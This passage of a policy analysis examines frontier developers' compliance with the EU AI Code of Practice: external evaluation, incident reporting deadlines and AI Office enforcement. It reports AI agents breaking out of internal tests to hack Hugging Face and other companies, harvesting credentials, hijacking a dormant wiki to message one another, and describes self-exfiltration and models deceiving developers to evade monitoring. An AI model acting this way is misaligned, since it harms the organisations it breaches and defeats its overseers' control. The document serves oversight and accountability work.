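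The other eight items may still have done more for safety than another set of benchmarks. In each of the two exercises on internal monitoring, an outsider spent three weeks looking for ways an AI agent could avoid detection and found new vulnerabilities. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is inadequate for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous while a company is using them only internally. The Code's wider duties cover some dangers from internal use, but its rule on outside evaluators applies mainly when a model enters the market.

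METR's access to Anthropic has also grown. For the 2025 pilot report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For the February 2026 Risk Report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. By October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access".

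Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that access, attributes it to the company's own pledge the month before. It also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The update says Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. It requires that evaluators not depend on the company financially or operationally, which resembles the Code's definition of independence. This is weak evidence of the Code's influence, because any sensible definition would include that requirement.

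METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This public disagreement is better evidence of METR's independence than a conflict-of-interest clause. It also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's policy, which requires a full review only after the company itself decides that a model has crossed the higher threshold.

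Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which is a reasonable compromise. The Code permits something similar, since it requires qualified evaluators to agree to protect commercial secrets.

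The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that more companies were carrying out internal and external evaluations, but that the external reviews were "far from independent". Anthropic's arrangement with METR has probably made its external reviews more independent since then. There is less public evidence of a similar change at the other signatories.

Coverage is also uneven across risks. METR works mainly on autonomy, sabotage and automated research, which fall under loss of control, while SecureBio specialises in biological risks. External evaluators supported Anthropic's assessment of manipulation risk for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI prefers to monitor this risk after release and may well not have commissioned an external test of it.

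### Why the texts are weaker than the duty

One explanation is that the firm commitments are in documents the public cannot see, such as the fuller Framework that OpenAI's text summarises. Even in the full Framework, the Code requires only a "high-level description" of how a company assesses risk, and it obliges signatories to use outside evaluators whether or not they repeat that duty in their own documents. OpenAI could therefore write only that it "may" use outside evaluators and still comply.

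But "we may" is not a fair summary of "we will". The same document includes the six-month schedule for Model Reports, with its exceptions and a reference to the relevant appendix of the Code. OpenAI could have summarised the rule on outside evaluators just as easily. California law offers a plausible reason for its caution. The document is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, and the state can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. Breaking a firm commitment made to meet the EU Code could therefore lead to a fine in California too.

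Alternatively, the companies may be relying on the exceptions, though this is hard to believe for flagship models in general. OpenAI could not have called Astra similarly safe on cyber offence after concluding that it had reached a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. It is also implausible that developers looked for qualified evaluators and found none for risks that established evaluators cover. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A developer might cite the two security incidents METR reported that year when judging whether it was qualified, but METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

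A failed search for evaluators is more plausible for newer or more restricted subjects. Few groups can test whether a model manipulates large populations, and much of the knowledge needed to test for nuclear risks is classified. Time could also be a problem, because a public call of 20 working days followed by 20 working days of testing takes eight weeks. Only about ten weeks passed between METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol and the release of GPT-6 Astra. A company that already works with suitable evaluators can avoid most of that delay.

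Even so, the exceptions do not explain the wording. They apply to a particular model and risk, so a company relying on them would naturally write that it will use outside evaluators unless an exception applies. "May" and "as needed" give it much more discretion. Most likely, OpenAI and Google often use outside evaluators but want to decide when, so they have avoided a public promise that would limit them. Their unpublished Frameworks may be stricter. Anthropic differs slightly because it evidently does not object to such a duty in principle. In June 2026, it proposed that governments require frontier developers to engage external evaluators.

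The AI Office could use the Model Reports to check how each company handled external evaluation for each risk and each model. If no outside evaluator took part, the company must explain which exception applied and why. If one did, the company must explain its choice of evaluator, describe the access and resources it provided, and state whether the findings influenced its decision to proceed. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. It could use such requests to obtain anything missing from the reports.

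The Office is also still working out what good outside evaluation involves. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the Commission has separately called for experts to advise on "embedded" evaluations. A company could argue for now that the standard for who qualifies is unsettled, but that argument doesn't address whether to use an outside evaluator at all.

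People outside the Office have less evidence of whether a company has complied. Evaluators could state how many days they had, which version of the model they tested and which risks they covered. Companies must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators who get access after release, so not finding the criteria on a company's website would be a sign of non-compliance. A failed search for evaluators should usually be noticeable too, because the field is small and a public call that stayed open for four weeks would be hard to miss.

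## Reporting of serious incidents

Commitment 9 of the Code requires a signatory whose model has contributed to serious harm to find out what happened and report it to the AI Office, in some cases within days. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI by July 2025, when the Code appeared.

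### What counts and when to report it

The Code relies on the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes from Article 3(49). An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
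- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which drew wide criticism from industry. In September 2025, the European Commission consulted on draft guidance for the separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). On 4 November 2025, it published a reporting template for the models the Code covers (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*).

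The Act's list of four harms does not mention cyberattacks, but the Code sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach". The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so a company could argue that it must report a breach only if it also causes one of the listed harms. But those harms have their own deadlines, so the cybersecurity deadline would then have little purpose. The drafters evidently thought a serious breach was reportable in itself.

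These are the deadlines for the first report in Zacherl's copy of the Code:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

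The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm, not proof. It may report later in exceptional circumstances.

The first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can add a root cause analysis later, along with any related patterns it found while monitoring the model. If the company lacks some of the required information, it must record that in the report.

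Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolution. The Code considers an incident resolved when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

A signatory must also look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police reports, news, social media and research papers, and must make it easy for users and other companies to report incidents to it or to the AI Office. This matters because the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the signatory learns of its model's involvement.

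The Code sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, while Article 55 requires only a report "without undue delay". Meta did not sign the Code, so it must report incidents but has no fixed deadline.

### From capability warnings to incident plans

Before the Code, Anthropic's and Google's promises to notify governments depended on a model's capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) recorded both promises that July. Anthropic promised to notify a government body if a model needed stronger protections than its ASL-2 Standard, the lower of the two safeguard levels it then used. Google's promise, which it retained in version 3.1 of its framework, also applied only once a model reached a critical capability level. Neither promise covered a less capable model that had already caused harm.

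Anthropic had also published a report in March 2025 on real attempts to misuse Claude and how it detected and responded to them. The report was useful, but Anthropic chose which cases to include and when to publish them.

OpenAI has since published the most detailed account of an incident procedure. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with these stages:

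1. Detection, through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press or a review of activity on and off its platform.
2. Triage, to decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify.
3. Investigation and response, to contain the incident, find its cause and scope, and fix the underlying problem.
4. External reporting, if OpenAI decides that a law requires it or that contacting outsiders is advisable for another reason.

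A separate plan for cybersecurity incidents may also cover some reportable events. OpenAI promises to report "within the required deadlines" but does not list those deadlines, so the public text adds none to those already in law.

OpenAI says it gathers information for the authorities from "the investigation and remediation phase". This could cause a problem because the Code may require a first report long before that phase ends, though the unpublished plan may well provide for an early report.

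At least part of this procedure was in place before OpenAI published the framework in May 2026. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* quoted OpenAI's description of formal incident plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call. The framework made the procedure more visible and tied it explicitly to legal reporting duties.

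The same comparison found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Google signed the Code and must report incidents anyway, so the missing information mainly prevents outsiders from seeing who at the company would decide whether an event is reportable.

Anthropic mentioned incident response when it announced its compliance framework, but did not describe the procedure in the announcement. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's 19-page AI framework*, Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal would have governments require developers to report a "Critical Safety Incident" within 15 days. The term includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls.

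xAI's August 2025 framework addressed an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event. In that case, xAI planned to notify law enforcement and, if necessary, shut the system down temporarily. This is a sensible emergency plan, but it is not a procedure for reporting a completed incident to a regulator. California's SB 53 requires frameworks to describe how a developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so xAI's later versions ought to cover this.

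### How SB 53 differs

OpenAI's procedure is headed "Critical safety incident identification and response", which also follows the wording of the Californian law. OpenAI uses one passage to address both the EU and Californian laws, although they cover different events.

| | AI Act and the Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Serious incident | Critical safety incident |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
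| Events covered | The four harms in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches in the Code | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control; certain deception of the developer |
| Is actual harm necessary? | Yes under the Act, though the Code treats a serious breach as enough | Yes, except for deception |
| First report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after awareness of the model's involvement | 15 days after discovery |
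| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Later reports | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report | No fixed series |

A company that waited until California's general deadline to report a cyberattack could be ten days late under the Code. But California's law, SB 53, covers some deceptive behaviour by a model even if nobody is hurt, and the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover this.

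The deception category is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that it applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. They argue that a developer may be unable to establish all of this without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. They also note that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, whereas a final report under the Code must explain the root cause.

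### The incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agent had been running on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, during an internal cybersecurity test.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). At the end of July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Meta and Google confirmed comparable cases. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

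Researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment.

The table sets out what is publicly known about reports to the AI Office.

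| Case | Did the AI Office hear from the company? | When? | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | Before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Yes | Before Anthropic's announcement at the end of July | Possibly, depending on how serious each breach was |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Yes, in an incident report | By 7 September; the Commission withheld the date | Doubtful, as no serious harm is evident |
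| Meta's case | Not publicly known | – | Depends on the harm; Meta is not bound by the Code's deadlines |
| Google's case | Not publicly known | – | Possibly, depending on how serious each breach was |

The timing in the first two rows comes from *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, which quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both providers had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public". The official's statement does not establish that either company had sent a formal report with everything the Code requires. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Euronews later described the documents the companies had provided as voluntary disclosures. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

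### Do unreleased models count?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the think tank cep notes that OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. The Next Web reports that OpenAI considered the unreleased model mainly responsible.

There are also good arguments against applying the exemption. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, notes that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes a test meant to be contained. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption is much harder to apply to it.

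The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its template framework, treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run. Signatories have promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". As a signatory, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that this promise excludes the months before release. But the Code cannot extend the Act, so OpenAI could still make that argument in a legal dispute.

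*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right, because it would be less clear whether an intrusion by an unreleased model alone had to be reported.

The type of harm could also be disputed. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) describes how the agent collected passwords and access keys and moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems. This fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breach better than any of the four harms in the Act. If the agent reached personal data, the incident might also involve a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

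### The deadlines for the Hugging Face case

Assuming the Code applied, OpenAI had five days to send its first report after learning that its models were involved. It said it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, and it must have known by 21 July, when it announced the connection. The exact date is not public, so the table uses both 16 and 21 July and assumes OpenAI sent the report on the last permitted day.

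| Report | If OpenAI knew on 16 July | If OpenAI knew on 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 21 July | 26 July |
| First update, if unresolved | 18 August | 23 August |
| Second update, if still unresolved | 15 September | 20 September |
| Final report | Within 60 days of resolution | Within 60 days of resolution |

If the Commission official was right, OpenAI contacted the AI Office in time even under the stricter assumption. Whether it met the deadline depends on what it sent, because a phone call or short message would not be enough unless OpenAI also submitted a report with the required information by the due date.

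The later deadlines are harder to check. The deadline for the final report depends on when OpenAI finished its corrective measures. OpenAI makes the first judgment about when they are complete, and no public source gives the date. If it finished on 1 September, for example, the final report would have been due by 31 October. The first report was due before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August, but any updates were due after that date.

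Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events and suspected a leading AI developer, but could not determine which model was responsible. Only OpenAI's own investigation established that, so Hugging Face could not have made OpenAI aware that its model was involved.

Anthropic's deadline would likewise have run from when it learned from its review that Claude was involved, even if the intrusion had happened much earlier. Under the Code, its report on the first incident could have included similar ones that occurred within the reporting period.

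### Near misses and the wiki

The wiki case better illustrates the scope of the definition. OpenAI filed a report about it, but Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identifies a breach of fundamental rights law. A dormant website full of messages between agents is hardly serious harm to property either.

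Hennis thinks a provision in the Code made reporting easier. Signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", so a company that is unsure can report without conceding that it broke the law. OpenAI also had a reputational reason to report. It had just said publicly that the industry needed standards for disclosing such events, and had promised a disclosure framework within weeks.

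Outsiders cannot tell whether the report was on time. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly. If the 15-day deadline applied, OpenAI may have missed it, or it may have filed long before the Commission confirmed the report. The Commission did not say which legal provision the report came under, so perhaps no fixed deadline applied.

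The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss alone does not require an incident report, but it can require a company to reassess its Framework or update a Model Report. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss eventually, but the Code allows a "reasonable" time for the update instead of a few days.

The Code's reporting deadlines don't suit some warnings. If a model copies its own weights to an outside server and an engineer deletes the copy before anyone can use it, a five-day deadline probably applies, because the Code lists self-exfiltration under serious breaches. If the model is caught just before the transfer, the event is a near miss with no fixed deadline, even though it reveals almost the same danger.

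The reason for a threshold is that developers run huge numbers of tests, many designed to provoke bad behaviour, and reporting every failed attempt would make the important cases hard to find. Arnold and Llerena suggest judging events by whether they would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. They would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced cyber or biological capabilities, and failures of safety or security, and would require a short report for most events. Both the Hugging Face and wiki cases would clearly qualify. This test is less precise than a list of harms, but the existing list is also vague.

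### What the public learns

Incident reports are confidential, and the Code does not require signatories to publish even a summary. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki, but only after the case became public. If researchers had not found the posts, the public might never have known about the event or the report.

Some secrecy is justified. A detailed report could reveal an unpatched software flaw or help someone repeat an attack, and companies may be more candid with a regulator if their admissions do not immediately become news. These are not strong reasons to withhold the date of a report on an incident that is already public. Publishing the date would let outsiders check whether the company met its deadline without revealing how the incident happened.

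California's law partly addresses this by requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report, starting in 2027, with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The AI Office could similarly publish the number of reports in each category and how many arrived late.

Even with better publication, companies could still fail to detect incidents. Outside researchers found the wiki, and OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach from the victim's disclosure. The Code suggests monitoring public forums as one way to track released models, and a company that did this well might have found the wiki posts earlier. For now, the AI Office depends heavily on companies noticing what their models have done, and the public learns of an incident only if the company chooses to disclose it or someone else finds out.

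## Enforcement by the EU AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies and test their models itself. The Commission can fine providers that break the AI Act.

### Powers and fines

| Article of the AI Act | Power | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests since 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it | None |
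| 93 | Require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider | None |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. By contrast, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

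The European Commission plans to use these powers only where informal talks are not enough. It calls its technical compliance dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and said before August that the dialogues would continue and might intensify.

The Office can evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to show whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Scientific Panel can prompt such an investigation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

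### When a company breaks its own framework

The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, withholding information or giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a corrective measure. A provider's breach of its own safety framework is not a separate offence, so the Commission would have to connect the breach to a legal duty. For example, if a company skipped a cyber test that its framework required, the Commission could argue that the company had breached its duty under Article 55 to assess systemic risks.

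That argument is easier to make against a signatory, because the Commission supervises signatories by checking whether they follow the Code, and the Code requires them to write frameworks and carry them out. The Office would probably raise the matter informally first. It could then demand the company's yearly assessment of its framework, which must record any failures to follow the framework. Evaluations, corrective measures and fines would come later, if at all. Under Article 101, the Commission takes a company's commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

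A company that did not sign the Code, such as Meta, is subject to the same powers and maximum fine as signatories. The Office has to judge the company's measures directly against Article 55, but in practice it still uses the Code as the standard. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, concludes from the first information requests that the Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

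### The first information requests

The AI Office sent those requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. The public learned of them two days later, when Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, confirmed them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some accounts give the date as 29 August, but both events happened before then.

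*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Euractiv, that figure refers to questions about copyright, which went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Only some developers of the "most advanced" models received questions about safety. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them, so a company that received no safety questions had not necessarily satisfied the Office.

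The safety questions covered three subjects:

- security, including how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of;
- external evaluation, including how much access outside evaluators get and what companies do with safety recommendations from outside;
- monitoring of how people use a model after its release.

OpenAI's and Google's public frameworks are least committal on the second subject. Both companies could keep their public wording and still have to tell the Office exactly what they did if it asked them these questions.

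The Office titled the document "Simple request for information". Companies are legally required to answer, but according to Euractiv, a company that ignores the first request receives a second and risks a fine only if it ignores that too. "Simple" probably refers to the first request.

In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests, along with several Chinese companies that she did not identify, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Sources differ on when the two American companies received theirs. Inside IT links them to the requests sent to more than 30 companies, which would mean August, while Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates them to October. The Office may have written to both companies twice.

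By late November the Commission had sent the companies further questions. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This question bears directly on OpenAI's framework, in which a model's ability to evade monitoring helps determine its tier for loss of control.

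On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's intrusions and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies. Stanciuc, who recounts the report, adds that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. If the Commission takes that view, a company could be liable for a poorly planned internal test as well as a poorly assessed release.

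The replies themselves are not public, and neither are those of the other recipients.

### Staff and pace

Stan reported in July 2026 that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. When asked about the Office's capacity to supervise advanced models, Virkkunen said that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The two figures probably cover different groups.

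If the safety chapter covers 5 to 15 providers, as the Code's drafters expected, 40 people would amount to roughly three to eight per company. They have to read the Frameworks, the Model Reports and their updates, the incident reports, and now the replies to the requests. That may be enough people to find gaps in the paperwork, but repeating a developer's own tests on several models a year would take far more. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

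Criticism grew during the autumn. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported complaints within the EU about the pace and resources of enforcement, including from an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to have the Commission follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

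Virkkunen answered that the existing law is adequate and that the Commission is using it. In October she said the law could deal with rogue AI systems (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). In September she wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

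The Office also gets help from outside its staff. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the Office on testing models. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The Office's confidential channel for whistleblowers could be more useful than any of these, because one employee who knows that a company skipped a test can save investigators months of work.

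About four and a half months passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion and Bloomberg's report. That is not long for a regulator using new powers for the first time, but OpenAI announced and released GPT-6 Astra during that time.

### Disputes over whether companies followed their frameworks

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks how AI companies change and apply their safety policies. Gallagher uses its findings to argue that OpenAI, Google and xAI each failed to follow a framework after signing the Code.

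xAI's case is the clearest, because its rule contained a number. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the model was meant for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher objects that a loss of control is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts by itself, as coding agents do. Her objection is persuasive, and a company that wants an exception for coding models can write one into its framework. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%. In June 2026, xAI removed the limit altogether.

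In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this rating. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

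Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both examined the text and found no such ambiguity. OpenAI's position was weak even on its own reading. Three months later, its Frontier Governance Framework described a cautious rule for uncertain cases, and that rule would have favoured applying the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex.

Google's dispute is about which model it had tested. On 12 February 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework required a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. Google said that the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that it had carried out further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep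 Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since its release.

The inference is plausible but unproven, and a high score in abstract reasoning does not show that a model is dangerous. The AI Office is better placed than the public to settle the matter. If Deep Think used a new model covered by the Code, Google had to give the Office a Model Report, or at least an interim one, by the day of release.

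All three disputes arose before the Commission could fine anyone. They also concern the companies' public frameworks, which may differ from the Frameworks in the Office's files. None is therefore an established breach of the Code, but they show the kind of disagreement the Office will have to resolve. They also show that companies tend to interpret their own rules in favour of releasing the model.

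### Rules that companies write for themselves

Those who defend letting companies choose their own risk tiers, tests and acceptance criteria usually argue that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set technical limits. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has made that case for California's SB 53 and argues that technologists should lead on standards. How quickly Astra outgrew ExploitBench supports his argument. A company can also revise its framework in weeks, while amending a European law takes years.

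Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a very costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company with less careful staff would face the same pressure, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether its decisions were reasonable.

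Making commitments legally enforceable can make this worse by rewarding companies for keeping them vague. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Her description is fair on safeguards, though the compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy. xAI's limit on dishonesty shows the same incentive. The limit was easy to check, and xAI removed it after critics caught the company exceeding it.

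Martino Lena points to less visible choices, such as how to score refusals. When Astra refused a request in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious because it made Astra look more capable. If a company counted refusals as failures, the same behaviour would make its model look safer.

The AI Office can do more than Gallagher suggests by treating the Code and the American state laws as much the same. A signatory must justify its criteria to the Office, which can reject them as inadequate under Article 55. The Office can therefore challenge a threshold as well as a company's failure to respect it. Virkkunen has already suggested a stricter standard than the companies use. According to Inside IT, she said that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. That standard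 might have required OpenAI to hold Astra back, whereas the Code permits a release if the remaining risk is acceptable.

Whether the Office can use this power depends mostly on its expertise. To tell OpenAI that a tier starts too high, it needs its own evidence of what models at that level can do. The November open letter therefore asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as those about evaluation results and computing power use. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. The Office has also planned a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of the most advanced models.

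Gallagher would go further and have an independent body write the standards instead of the companies. US accounting works this way, with an independent board setting the rules under a federal regulator's oversight. The EU already has a route to something similar. Once a European harmonised standard for these models exists, companies will be able to rely on it instead of the Code. Developers' experts may well help draft the standard, but no single company could rewrite it after an unfavourable test result.

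### Revising the Code

The European Commission's August notice on enforcement does not mention a revision of the Code. For now, the Commission is clarifying the existing text through its October report on responsibility for risk and its work on what qualifies an external evaluator. Clarifying the text is quicker than revising it and does not require companies to decide again whether to sign, but guidance can only interpret the commitments companies have already made.

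Martino Lena wants the next revision to include a list of the points in a model's lifecycle at which a developer has to make a judgment that science cannot settle. The AI Office would maintain the list, and each company would record what it decided at each point and why. The Office could then compare companies and ask about the outliers. Lena suggests the Office could start with choices already visible in public documents, such as OpenAI's treatment of refusals, without waiting for the companies to contribute.

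## How much of the change the Code caused

A company whose new text matches the Code may already have been doing what the text describes. California's SB 53 may also have required the text, or a more capable model may have made it necessary. Companies also influenced the Code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likens the Code's Framework to companies' existing safety policies, and its Model Report to the model cards they already published.

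### What companies already did

In April 2025, Stelling, Yang and colleagues matched the measures in the Code's third draft, which differs from the final version, with companies' existing documents. That November, the Future of Life Institute compared the final version with eight developers' frameworks. It described what each framework contained but did not judge whether any developer complied.

Three of the eight, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had no public framework. The comparison uses Anthropic's text from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025, which show what those companies had promised before the Code appeared. Google's text dates from September 2025, after the Code, but version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, shows its earlier position.

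| What the Code requires | Precedent before July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Capability tiers with safeguards attached | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had them |
| Analysis of how a model could cause harm | All three promised it, though none published complete risk models |
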